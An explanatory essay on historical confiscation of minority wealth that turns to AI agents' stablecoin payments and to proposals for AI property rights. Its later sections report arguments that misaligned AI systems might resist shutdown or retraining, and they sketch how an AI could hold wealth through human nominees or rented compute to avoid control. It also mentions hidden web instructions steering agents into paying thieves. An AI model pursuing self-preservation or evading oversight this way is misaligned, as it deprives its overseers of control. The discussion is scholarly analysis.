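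Taxpayers had two weeks to pay in cash, so it mattered a great deal how quickly they could turn their wealth into money. For example, officials might assess two non-Muslim merchants at 8,000 lira of income each, so that each owes 4,000. One has 5,000 lira in the bank and pays. The other has put his savings into a workshop worth 10,000 lira. Because hundreds of other people are selling property in the same fortnight, he gets only 40% of its value and loses the whole workshop to pay the same bill. A Muslim competitor with the same income owes 1,000 lira. If a taxpayer missed the deadline, the state could seize his property and that of relatives who lived with him, and send him to a labour camp.

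Non-Muslims were liable for 83% of the tax assessed in Istanbul, although Christians and Jews had made up about a quarter of the city's population in 1935. Ağır and Artunç assembled records of Istanbul firms from 1926 to 1950. After the tax, far more non-Muslim firms closed, while closures of Muslim firms did not increase. Fewer non-Muslims started new firms, and more Muslims did, some with money that the tax had raised. Both groups lived through the same wartime inflation and shortages, so the war alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The war may explain some of the difference, because non-Muslims did more of the foreign trade that it had interrupted.

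The government wanted a Muslim business class and got more Muslim firms, but many of the new ones soon closed. Ağır and Artunc (2019), in *The Wealth Tax of 1942 and the Disappearance of Non-Muslim Enterprises*, conclude that the tax replaced older, more productive firms with weaker ones and held back economic growth. Their productivity claim draws on the general finding that older firms tend to be more productive, because weak firms usually fail early. The closures are better established than their cost to the economy.

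The tax lasted less than a year and a half. Parliament abolished it in March 1944, wrote off the unpaid bills and released the people in the camps. Firms that had already closed did not reopen, and few non-Muslims could be sure the government would not do the same again.

### Indonesia's ban on rural shops

A trader who has paid his taxes may still depend on the state's permission to do business. In 1959 President Sukarno's government in Indonesia banned foreign nationals from keeping shops outside provincial and district capitals, starting on 1 January 1960. Most of the affected shopkeepers were Chinese. Some did not know whether they counted as foreigners, because Indonesia and China had not yet put their 1955 treaty on dual nationality into effect.

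Owners had to hand their shops over to Indonesian citizens, preferably to cooperatives. In West Java the army also ordered many Chinese families to leave the villages. About 100,000 people left for China in 1960. Some families kept a business going through a relative who was a citizen, or through an Indonesian nominee.

A ban of this kind can cost a shop's owner most of its value even if the state confiscates nothing. Suppose a village shop has stock worth 10,000 rupiah, customers who owe it another 6,000, and a location and regular customers worth 8,000 in future profits. Everybody knows the owner has to leave by the end of the year, so he gets only 6,000 for the stock. He collects only 2,000 of the debts, because customers have less reason to repay someone who will never lend to them again. He gets nothing for the future profits. He leaves with 8,000 rupiah from a business that was worth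 24,000.

Villagers could lose as well. Chinese shopkeepers had often bought their crops and sold to them on credit, and many cooperatives had neither the capital nor the contacts to replace them. The damage is difficult to measure, partly because the government had also disrupted trade a few months earlier, in August 1959, when it cut the value of 500- and 1,000-rupiah notes by 90% and froze most of the money in larger bank accounts. This measure applied to everyone, but it was especially hard on traders who kept their savings in cash. Gold coins would have kept their value because, unlike banknotes, they did not depend on the state's promise.

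### Germany's price for leaving

The Nazi government's main tax on emigrants began under Chancellor Heinrich Brüning. In 1931, during a financial crisis, he introduced a 25% tax on the wealth of rich people who moved abroad. The Nazis lowered the threshold, and from May 1934 the tax applied to anyone with assets of 50,000 reichsmarks or a yearly income above 20,000, according to Buggle, Mayer and colleagues in *The Refugee's Dilemma*. A contemporary JTA report, *Nazis Exacted $70,000,000 Flight Tax in 4 Years*, put the receipts at $375,000 in the last fiscal year before the Nazis took power and $18 million in 1935–36. One Jewish family paid $6.4 million in 1934–35.

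Emigrants often lost less to the flight tax than to the limits on transferring the rest of their money. From 1934 the authorities put that money into a blocked account and changed only a fraction of it into foreign currency. *Financial Destruction* (Ritschl, 2019) reports that the office in charge of these transfers paid out about 80% of all claims in 1934 but only 10% in 1938. These percentages include payments on Germany's foreign debts, so they are only a rough guide to what emigrants received.

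At those rates, a family with 100,000 reichsmarks would have paid 25,000 in flight tax and had 75,000 left. It could have taken 60,000 of that abroad in 1934, but only 7,500 in 1938. For 1933 to 1937, Ritschl estimates that emigrants lost 77% of their wealth on average.

The government said it wanted Jews to leave, but these charges gave families with property a reason to stay. That changed after the pogrom of November 1938, when the state also imposed a levy on Jews who remained in Germany. The levy took 20%, and later 25%, of the assets they had been forced to declare, and raised more than 1.1 billion reichsmarks. Emigration then rose sharply. Ritschl thinks the levy contributed to the rise because it made staying less attractive, although the violence was reason enough to flee.

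From 1938, the state obtained about two-thirds of the wealth that Jews had registered. The owners spent some of the rest or gave it to poor relief, and much of the remainder went to German buyers who paid far less than the market price. The total was smaller than the Nazis had expected. In *Fiscal destruction*, Ritschl (2019) notes that officials believed Jews owned up to 20% of Germany's wealth, although they made up 0.77% of the population. He estimates that their share of wealth was close to their share of the population, and concludes that the proceeds were much too small to support an economic explanation of the Holocaust.

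#### Barriers on the other side of the border

More than two-thirds of Germany's Jews were still in the country at the end of 1938. Buggle and colleagues asked whether they had stayed because they underestimated the danger or because they had nowhere to go. The researchers used a list of Jewish residents, with dates of emigration, detention and deportation, that the German Federal Archives had compiled from more than 1,000 sources.

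Buggle and colleagues first had to work out whether people left because their friends did. Friends in the same town face the same threats, so they may leave together without influencing one another. The researchers therefore looked at people who were born in the same place, within five years of each other, but now lived in different cities. People were more likely to emigrate if many of these distant contacts already had. An increase of one standard deviation in the contacts' past emigration raised a person's yearly chance of leaving by 1.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the average.

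They then used the results to simulate different policies abroad. If other countries had let refugees work freely after the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, emigration would have been 12 to 20% higher and deaths after deportation 6 to 10% lower. They conclude that barriers in the receiving countries kept more people in Germany than a failure to see the danger did. When 32 governments met at Evian in July 1938 to discuss the refugees, only the Dominican Republic was willing to commit to taking more.

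The simulations assume that people would have responded to new policies as the model predicts. The records also do not cover individuals' wealth or education, so the study cannot show how many people stayed because of the exit charges. But its findings mean that abolishing those charges would not have been enough, because a family with all its savings in cash could still have had no country to move to.

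### What happened to Uganda's businesses

In August 1972 Amin gave Uganda's Asians 90 days to leave and let them take very little money. Committees dominated by soldiers handed out the shops, factories and houses the Asians left behind, many of them to army officers and other supporters of the regime.

Many of the new shopkeepers sold the stock and could not replace it. They had the building and the goods, but not the previous owner's suppliers, credit or knowledge of the trade. This is probably the best reason to call commercial wealth hard to seize. A soldier who takes over a maize field can grow maize on it, but a seized shop loses much of its value without the previous shopkeeper.

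Land did not always keep its value either. Two Asian families, the Madhvanis and the Mehtas, had owned large sugar estates. Uganda produced about 150,000 tonnes of sugar in 1968, but by the early 1980s the industry had almost collapsed. The fields were still there, but the mills needed engineers, spare parts and working capital. The state could still give the estates back, which it could not do with shop stock that officers had sold in 1973. Both families returned in the 1980s and rebuilt their businesses, and President Yoweri Museveni's government later restored thousands of buildings to their former owners.

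The state lost taxes from businesses that closed, and it had to import goods that Ugandan factories had once made. It is hard to say how much of the country's economic decline the expulsion caused, because Amin also seized British-owned companies, spent heavily on the army and ended his rule in a war with Tanzania. But the people who ordered the seizure did not bear these losses themselves. An officer who got a free shop was better off even if the treasury was poorer, and Amin needed the army's loyalty more than he needed a balanced budget.

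### Why rulers sometimes waited

Rulers could easily rob these groups, yet some left them alone for decades. The simplest explanation is that a ruler who doesn't take everything can tax the group again each year. Suppose a king can either seize everything a group owns, which would raise £6,000, or collect £1,000 a year from it, starting next year, for as long as it stays. If he values a pound next year at nine-tenths of a pound today, the yearly payments are worth £9,000 to him now, so he gains more by taxing the group than by seizing its wealth.

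Two changes can reverse the decision:

- **An urgent need for money.** If a war makes a pound next year worth only eight-tenths of a pound today, the yearly payments are worth £4,000, and the king gains by seizing the £6,000.
- **A substitute.** If the king could raise £500 a year from other lenders once the group had gone, keeping it would bring in only £500 a year more. At the original nine-tenths, that is worth £4,500, which is again less than £6,000.

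Henry III's reign fits the case of urgent need. Parliament refused him new taxes after 1237, and he then fought expensive campaigns in France and helped to pay for the pope's wars. He took money from the Jewish community until it had little left to give. In 1256 he promised a favourite, Guy de Lusignan, 500 marks from the next Jewish payments, but by December there was still no money, and he had to find 250 marks elsewhere. Edward I had a better substitute for Jewish payments in the wool tax. The calculation also leaves out that other people may pay the king to get rid of the group, as Parliament did with its grant of 1290.

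A ruler who wants to keep such a group for its taxes may still treat it badly. Henry stopped his lenders from emigrating, and until 1280 the Crown took all the property of any Jew who became a Christian. Koyama contrasts these lenders with merchants in strong guilds, which could organise a boycott of any ruler who robbed a member.

*Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama, 2019) describes how soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in France on the morning of 22 July 1306. Philip IV expelled the Jews and had his officials collect the debts that Christians owed them. The Crown let Jews return within about a decade, then expelled them again in 1394. Kings had less to lose by robbing lenders if they could invite them back later, as long as some were still willing to come.

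### Which assets each method reaches

Portable wealth protects its owner only if the owner can leave and someone at the destination will honour the claim. Money already in a foreign bank was much safer than Elias of London's bonds, but only if its owner had left the country. German law required residents to declare foreign assets and sell them to the central bank on demand, and the state could confiscate everything they owned if they hid any.

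Commercial wealth is therefore harder to seize than land mainly when it consists of coin or foreign balances. Many middleman minorities kept much of their wealth in shop stock and local loans, which a government could make nearly worthless without finding or moving them. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the cases above and assume officials enforce the rules.

| Asset | Cancelling debts | Special tax due in cash | Withdrawing a licence | Charging for exit |
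|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | No direct loss | Heavy loss; the owner cannot sell quickly at a fair price | Little loss, unless farming needs a permit | Heavy loss; the land stays behind |
| Shop stock | No direct loss | Moderate to heavy loss in a rushed sale | Heavy loss, unless the owner can trade elsewhere | Heavy loss; the goods are bulky and buyers know he must sell |
| Loan to a local borrower | Total loss | Heavy loss if the lender must sell the loan or call it in early | Moderate loss; borrowers have less reason to repay | Heavy loss; an exile can rarely collect |
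| Gold or silver coin | No loss | The owner can pay at once, but loses what he pays | No loss | Depends on border searches |
| Banknotes | No loss, unless the state cancels the notes | The same as for coin | No loss | Heavy loss under currency controls |
| Balance held abroad | No loss, if the foreign debtor honours it | Little loss, unless officials can threaten the owner | No direct loss | Little loss if the owner is already abroad; heavy loss if he must declare it |
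| Skill | No loss | Officials can tax the income, but not take the skill | Heavy loss of income if the work needs a licence | Little loss, if another country admits the owner and recognises the skill |

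## Are AI agents already being steered into liquid assets?

Some AI agents now pay for things with digital money that is as liquid and portable as a merchant's coins. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task, such as booking a trip, without a person directing every step. It cannot open a bank account in its own name, but a developer can give it a cryptocurrency wallet. This resembles channeling, except that the money belongs to a person or a company, and agents would probably use the same kind of money for very small purchases even if banks accepted them as customers.

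### Why an agent can use a wallet but not open an account

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their customers are. PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* explains that banks require government-issued ID and that a credit card needs a physical applicant. A company can be a customer without a passport because the law treats it as a person and a bank can check its registration and directors. An AI agent is not a legal person and has nothing comparable for a bank to check.

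The barrier to AI agents holding money is legal rather than technical. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan 2026) cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who pointed out in 2014 that a bank could let anyone who knew the passcode operate an account, with no name attached to it. A cryptocurrency wallet already works much like this. It consists of two very long numbers called keys. The public key produces an address to which anyone can send money, and the private key signs payments from that address. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, check that the signature is valid but not who made it, so a program with the private key can spend the money just as a person can.

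The money in an agent's wallet is usually a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the same value as an ordinary currency, most often the US dollar. With the most common type, the issuer creates one token for each dollar it receives, invests the dollar in safe assets such as Treasury bills, and promises to buy the token back for a dollar. Airre and Lijour's *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents* puts the total value of all stablecoins at $305.8 billion. Agents mostly use USDC, which the American company Circle issues.

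A stablecoin is more like a banknote than a gold coin, because its value depends on the issuer's promise. In March 2023, the stablecoin USDC briefly fell below 90 cents after its issuer, Circle, revealed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. Stablecoins are also fairly visible to the state, because anyone can follow the transfers on the blockchain, although the record shows addresses rather than names.

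### How x402 works

In May 2025, the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a standard that lets a program pay for something on the web as part of asking for it. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required". Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains that engineers reserved this code in 1997 for paid web content, but hardly anyone used it. If an agent wants a weather forecast that costs three cents, the purchase goes like this:

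1. The agent asks the seller's server for the forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402 and the price.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to pay three cents, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that processes these payments, checks the authorisation and transfers the money.
5. The server sends the forecast.

The agent needs no account with the seller, and the seller never sends a bill. However, Airre and Lijour note that the extra exchange of messages takes time, and that payment can go through without delivery, or delivery without payment, because the two are separate steps.

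### What companies have built

Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. In its announcement, which ForkLog reproduces, Coinbase told developers: "Let your agent manage funds, hold identity, and transact onchain without human intervention." *Coinbase Unveils Agentic Wallets to Power Autonomous AI Spending and Investing* (Grant, 2026) adds that agents can also use the wallets to trade tokens and earn a return on investments. The user caps how much an agent can spend in a session, and Coinbase's system enforces limits on each transaction.

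Amazon's cloud business has since worked with Coinbase and the payments company Stripe to add stablecoin payments to its tools for building agents. Developers connect a wallet, fund it with stablecoins or ordinary money, and set a spending limit. PYMNTS reports that payments take about 200 milliseconds and that Warner Bros. Discovery is testing the system as a way to sell its content to agents.

Despite the announcements, most agents still need a person to approve each transaction. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, a confirmation that takes 5 to 15 seconds costs 3 to 10 cents if the user's time is worth $25 an hour. Approving a one-cent purchase therefore costs more than the purchase itself, so companies are working on ways for users to give permission in advance.

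### How much money moves

The most widely quoted figure is $73 million across 176 million x402 payments, from Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report for the trading firm Keyrock. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security firm, gives the period as May 2025 to April 2026. Noda, in *Coinbase's Agentic.Market*, reports a figure of about $50 million that accompanied a Coinbase product launch that April. Visa and the data firm Artemis found $15 million after trying to exclude test payments and "wash" payments, which people make to themselves to inflate the numbers.

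The latest figures show many more payments but not much more money. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* gives the number and value of payments in the busiest week of 2026. Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often* identifies it as the week of 17 August. The averages in the table are the value divided by the number of payments.

| Source | Period | Payments | Value | Average payment |
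|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Noda | May 2025 to 20 April 2026 | 165 million | About $50 million | 30 cents |
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15 million | 14 cents |
| iProUP | One week in August 2026 | 8.7 million | $367,950 | 4 cents |

Harvey and Visa cover almost the same period and the same payment standard, so the $58 million difference between their figures is probably largely activity that Artemis did not consider real commerce. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) reports that a craze for memecoins, tokens that people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble, also inflated the count in late 2025. According to CryptoSlate, the adjusted monthly value peaked at $5.15 million in November 2025 and then fell by 77%. Even if every week matched the busiest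 one of 2026, the annual total would be only about $19 million.

The more recent counts are hard to reconcile. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, reports an estimate by the analytics firm Chainalysis that Base, the blockchain Coinbase runs, had processed about 138.5 million payments by the end of September. Base had already passed 119 million by about July, which suggests roughly 20 million more over the summer. But another firm, Token Terminal, counted 66.3 million payments in 90 days across all networks. Either most of the summer's payments took place on other blockchains or the firms count differently.

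None of these figures shows how many buyers were AI agents. A blockchain records a signature from an address, so a simple script that buys the same data every hour would look the same as an agent that decided to buy it. PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) also warns that truly autonomous commerce is harder to measure than the headline counts suggest.

### Exclusion or convenience?

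Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, says AI agents use stablecoins because they are excluded from banks. FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* reports his March 2026 prediction that more agents than humans would soon be making transactions, and that the agents would use cryptocurrency because they cannot pass identity checks. He is right about the checks, but his company has a commercial interest in agents using stablecoins, since it created x402, runs Base, supplies the wallets and receives part of the interest on USDC's reserves.

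The alternative explanation is that stablecoins are cheaper for small payments. A card payment carries a fixed fee of about 30 cents, whereas Harvey puts the cost of a stablecoin transfer on a network like Base at a hundredth of a cent. If an agent bought a thousand three-cent forecasts for $30 and paid for each one separately, the fees would add $300 by card or 10 cents by stablecoin. Harvey finds that 76% of x402 payments were for less than 30 cents.

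These fees don't depend on who is paying. A person with a bank account and perfect credit would face the same 30-cent charge on a three-cent forecast. Visa blames fixed card fees for the failure of small web payments in the 1990s, which left websites dependent on advertising. Even if banks opened accounts for AI agents, the agents would still have a good reason to buy forecasts with stablecoins.

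Harvey goes further and calls blockchains "a necessity" for agents, which is too strong. A seller could add up a month's forecasts and charge $30 to a card, so that the fixed card fee applies only once. Many companies that sell data already bill this way. Stablecoins have a clearer advantage when an agent buys one item from each of a thousand sellers and may never use most of them again. Harvey wrote his report with Coinbase and Tempo, a company that runs a payments blockchain, so both companies had an interest in the conclusion.

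Card fees also explain the number of stablecoin payments better than their total value. By June 2026, payments of more than $1 made up 95% of the value moved through x402 on Base, according to Chainalysis data reported by TFTC. A fixed 30-cent fee takes 30% of a $1 purchase but only 1.5% of a $20 one. Sellers and developers must have had other reasons for using stablecoins for larger purchases, and exclusion from banks may be one of them.

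The choice of USDC over other stablecoins owes a lot to x402's design. The largest stablecoin, Tether's USDT, makes up about 60% of the stablecoin market, but Harvey finds that 98.6% of x402 payments were in USDC. Airre and Lijour explain that early versions of x402 on Ethereum-type blockchains relied on a feature that USDT lacked. Later versions accept more tokens, but by then sellers and wallets had settled on USDC.

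### Cards and delegated accounts

Several payment systems let an agent spend someone else's money without having its own bank account, much as an employee does with a company card. Visa has adapted its card network so that a user can give an agent a substitute card number. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, a user signs a digital mandate that sets out what an agent may buy. Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol handles cards as well as stablecoins.

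Visa expects agents to keep using cards for ordinary purchases such as flights and subscriptions, and to use stablecoins for small payments between programs. Visa earns its money from cards, so it too has an interest in this forecast. But according to Stellar, Visa has also joined the foundation that promotes x402. This suggests that it does not expect cards to handle every payment.

These alternatives weaken the exclusion account. Banks refuse to take agents as customers, but they do not stop customers from using them. Delegation still has practical obstacles. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June 2026 discussion of them among lawyers, academics and people from the payments industry. Banks would have to redesign their systems to let account holders give agents limited spending powers. Fraud filters also treat automated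 behaviour as suspicious, so they may block an agent that has its user's full permission. OpenAI withdrew a pilot that let people buy things directly through its chatbot.

### Who owns the money?

The money in an agent's wallet belongs to the person or company the agent acts for. According to Clifford Chance, an AI agent cannot currently own assets, make contracts or bear liability in its own name. An agent that controls the wallet's private key still does not own the money, just as a shop assistant with the key to the till does not own the takings.

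Suppose a company gives an agent $500 in USDC to buy data, and the agent makes another $200 by trading tokens. The company owns all $700 and can spend it on land, shares or a data centre. A ban on landownership pushed a Chinese merchant's savings into other assets, but the agent has no savings of its own. The rules about bank accounts affect how the company pays for things, not what it may own. The agent could have its own savings if lawmakers adopted any of the proposals to let AI systems hold property.

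The company has both the legal title to the money and the benefit of it, so the agent is not a nominee either. The spending limits in Agentic Wallets protect the owner's own money, so they are not asset caps, although they look similar. Owners have good reason to set them, because hidden instructions in a web page can trick an agent into paying a thief.

It is harder to decide who owns an AI agent when its ownership records have been lost. Fagan imagines such a program, which writes a newsletter, collects subscriptions, pays its own bills and could keep running for years. If investigators can trace the program to its creator, Fagan would usually give it to that person. If they cannot, he would give it to the first person who takes control of it, and the government could offer a bounty if nobody thought it worth taking. He worries mainly about tax, because an ownerless program that paid none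 could undercut businesses that did. Under either rule, the program becomes someone's property and owns nothing itself.

### Who can freeze the money, and who is responsible for it?

Montesquieu admired wealth that merchants could send abroad without leaving a trace. A stablecoin crosses borders in seconds, but its issuer can block transfers. The program that tracks balances of USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle, also contains a list of blocked addresses. If Circle adds an AI agent's address to the list, the agent can still sign payments with its private key, but the program rejects every transfer to or from that address.

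Circle used this power in August 2022, when the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that made cryptocurrency payments harder to trace, and Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the sanctioned addresses. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens on a lawful order. A government could therefore stop agents' payments without finding the agents or their keys. iProUP reports that USDC made up 99.3% of the value of x402 payments by the second quarter of 2026, so an order to Circle could reach nearly all the money.

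Companies other than the issuer can also block a payment. Facilitators can refuse to process payments that fail a sanctions check, and Coinbase can enforce limits on the wallets it supplies. The owner can protect some of the money by moving it into bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it, but few sellers on x402 would accept bitcoin. The person or company that owns the money bears the loss, whoever blocks the payment.

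Regulators have said much less about who is responsible when an agent spends badly. Harvey notes that neither the GENIUS Act nor the European Union's laws on cryptocurrency and AI deal with autonomous payments between machines. In Britain, the Treasury has indicated that its new payments rules will cover agents, and the Financial Conduct Authority plans to issue guidance. Some participants in the June discussion thought existing British law already covered the simplest cases. Starting a payment on a customer's behalf is a regulated activity, so whoever operates the agent must be authorised or work through a firm that is.

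That still leaves disputes over what the customer authorised. In one example from the Clifford Chance discussion, a customer sets a limit of £200 and the agent finds the right product for £202. If the agent buys it anyway, the customer might blame the company that runs the agent, the developer of the AI model or the shop that accepted the order. Card companies can reverse a disputed purchase, but they designed their procedures for people who place one order at a time. Visa says there is no settled way to reverse a payment once agents are paying other agents thousands of times an hour.

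## Which assets might be withheld from AI systems, and what would they hold instead?

Restricting what AI systems may own would matter only if lawmakers first let them own something. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that the law treats AI systems as objects everywhere it has ruled on the question. Some writers want to change this, and the most detailed proposal would let AI systems own property but restrict what they could do with it.

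### Salib and Goldstein on private-law rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. It focuses on systems that can carry out long plans at least as well as people and are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people don't want. The rights are meant to protect humans, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

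Under present law, a company can switch off or retrain a misaligned AI system, which gives the system a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma: whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, but both would be better off if neither did. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

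A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each such trade is worth 3 to each side, both have gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, which is more than either could get from a surprise attack. The system needs property rights because otherwise someone could take its payment as soon as it earned it. It also needs the right to sue, because people who were free to destroy it could threaten it instead of bargaining.

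This result depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their simple model and say that adding it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade were worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 300. Trade beats a surprise attack only if its value falls by less than 0.06% from one trade to the next. With one trade a day, that means discounting next year by less than about 20%. Peace through trade therefore requires frequent trade and a fairly secure future. In the Pale of Settlement, the loss of a secure future made debts dangerous.

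#### What they would withhold

Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, because a system that rapidly became more powerful might no longer gain from cooperating. They would also withhold a right to reproduce, because software is easy to copy and AI systems could soon outnumber people and coordinate with their own copies. Comprehensive privacy rights would let a system develop dangerous abilities in secret. People would also find it harder to judge the system's strength, and misjudging it can lead to war.

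AI systems could use their property to gain power, so Salib and Goldstein suggest attaching duties to it. The law could forbid AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence, or from improving their own capabilities without human oversight. It could also require them to record what they use their computing power for and to give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, penalties would depend on how much it helped the system escape control.

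Salib and Goldstein are undecided about political rights for AI systems. Without a vote, AI systems could not stop a government from taxing away their earnings. But foreign companies and non-citizens often cannot vote either, and they argue that few governments tax away those groups' earnings, because both sides would lose the benefits of trade. The history of middleman minorities is less reassuring, since Henry III taxed England's Jewish lenders so heavily that he destroyed a source of revenue.

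### Assadi and Sekatskaya

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems with property would hesitate to rob humans because each system might be robbed next. He compares this with Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, but then nobody's property would be safe.

Assadi's argument would still apply if human labour became worthless, but Salib and Goldstein's requires people to have something to sell. An AI system short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. If it were short of energy, which people also need, it might prefer to do without them.

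Assadi also thinks property rights would encourage companies to solve alignment. If AI systems could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only by building a system willing to share those wages with it.

Assadi's argument about robbery is weaker when the victims are an easily recognised group. When Edward I expelled England's Jews, members of Parliament don't seem to have feared that they would be next, since they granted him a record tax the same year. Assadi accepts that AI systems might agree to respect only one another's property, but thinks this is less likely if they join the human economy gradually and have rights in it. He also accepts that a single all-powerful system would have no reason to respect anyone's property. He thinks there is a 5 to 10% chance of an explosion in AI software that could produce such a system.

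Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes guaranteeing certain assets to AI systems instead of withholding them. An AI system would own its weights and the compute (chips and data-centre capacity) it needs to exist. She thinks the main reason a superintelligent system might seize power is that humans can turn it off, so she would also make deleting one a crime.

These property rights would be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. If that meant the system could not sell its compute or borrow against it, the compute would be secure but completely illiquid. It is unclear how much compute a system needs to exist. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon 2026) argues that suspending a system need not destroy it if someone stores its weights and current state. On that view, a system might need only storage, which costs far less than the chips to run it. But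 if every running copy were entitled to its own chips, anyone who ran another copy would create a new claim to compute. Sekatskaya leaves the treatment of copies for later debate.

### Opponents of any AI ownership

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting personhood to today's most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, partly because they are unlikely to be conscious. Alexander and Simon name Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark as prominent people who worry that rights would make it harder to require an off-switch. Alexander and Simon reply that this problem doesn't arise if an AI system has only the kind of personhood a corporation has, because a state can dissolve a corporation.

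Several American states have barred AI systems from owning any asset by banning AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as states with such laws. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine legislatures that have introduced or passed laws denying AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral status. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2.

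The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, still pending in June 2026, would bar AI systems from owning real estate, intellectual property, financial accounts or digital assets. Everything an AI system produced or managed would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors or managers.

A total ban like Ohio's would prevent channeling, which can happen only if AI systems have some property rights but not others.

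Most of these writers are debating whether AI systems should own anything, which is a separate question from whether to cap how much they own. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) comes fairly close to a cap when it suggests that current law might allow at most "bounded expense delegation", which would let an AI system spend within set limits on a person's behalf. But like the spending limits on today's crypto wallets, this would not cap the system's own wealth.

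### If AI systems could not own land

Lawmakers could let AI systems own every kind of property but one. Nobody has tried this, so we can only infer the likely effects from what restricted minorities did and what AI systems need. One example would be a system that designs industrial enzymes and has saved $100 million of its own.

A ban on owning land would matter little to an AI system that doesn't need a farm or a house. Such a system would hold land mainly as an investment. If it planned to put $10 million into farmland, it could instead buy shares in a listed company that owns farms and earn much the same return. It could also lend the money to farmers and collect interest instead of rent. Listed shares are easier to sell than fields, so the ban would make its wealth somewhat more liquid if it bought shares.

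Lawmakers might want such a ban to stop rich AI systems from outbidding families for houses. But if the enzyme system bought newly issued shares in a property company, the company could use the money to outbid the same families. To prevent that, the law would also have to limit AI shareholdings in companies that own land, and probably AI loans to those companies.

The ban would matter much more if it covered sites for data centres and power stations. It would then be a restriction on compute.

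### If AI systems could not own compute

For AI systems, compute is much closer than farmland to what land was for a minority in a farming society. An agent with more compute can do more work and run more copies of itself, much as a farmer with more fields can grow more grain. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares compute to food, because an AI agent cannot run without it, but a person can eat only so much.

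A data centre is also nearly as hard to move or hide as a field. Lorries could carry away the chips, but not the building or its connection to the power grid. Officials can find a large data centre by its electricity use.

The comparison between land and computing hardware has limits. A field may stay productive for centuries, while chips become outdated within years and factories can make more of them. An evicted farmer also can't take his field with him, but an AI system can move its weights to another data centre if someone there will let it run.

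An AI system barred from owning chips could rent them instead. Suppose the enzyme system needs a million hours of chip time a year, and an hour costs $2 on its own chips or $3 on rented ones. The ban would cost it $1 million a year but would not reduce the work it could do in each hour. The greater danger is that the data centre's owner might refuse to renew the contract. Indo-Fijian farmers faced the same risk when leases expired, but those who lost their leases could look for other work, whereas an AI system that lost all its compute would stop running.

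To reduce that risk, the system would probably hold more cash so that it could pay a new supplier at short notice. It might also buy several years of computing time in advance, which would protect it from rising prices as long as the supplier honoured the contract. Shares in data-centre companies would be a partial hedge, because they would tend to rise in value when rents did.

Intellectual property could also help. If the system invented a method that halved the chip time its work required, its rent would fall by half, and it could license the method to others. It would first need a clear right to its own inventions. In an example from Fagan, an AI system sets up a business using software that depends on its parent company's patents, and the income essentially belongs to the parent.

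A ban on owning compute could also create a middleman in the ordinary sense. The enzyme system might rent idle chips from thousands of small owners for $2.50 an hour and rent them out to other AI systems for $3. If it handled ten million hours a year, it would earn $5 million before expenses without owning any chips. The ban alone would not make it a broker, because it would also need credit, customers and some advantage over established firms, as did the families who opened shops when they could not buy farms.

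Human nominees would be harder to police. The system could lend a person $50 million to buy a data centre, on terms that gave the system nearly all the income as interest. The land register and company accounts would show a human owner with a large debt. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that when people set up a shell company or trust for an AI agent, it still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. The nominee could therefore compete with the system for control of the data centre, and the system would have to rely on its loan contract.

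Lawmakers could close most of these routes by forbidding AI systems to use compute without a human owner's permission. But this would be much more than a restriction on property, because the owner could then switch the system off at any time. It would also hinder the trades that Salib and Goldstein hope will keep the peace, since computing time is the payment in their main example.

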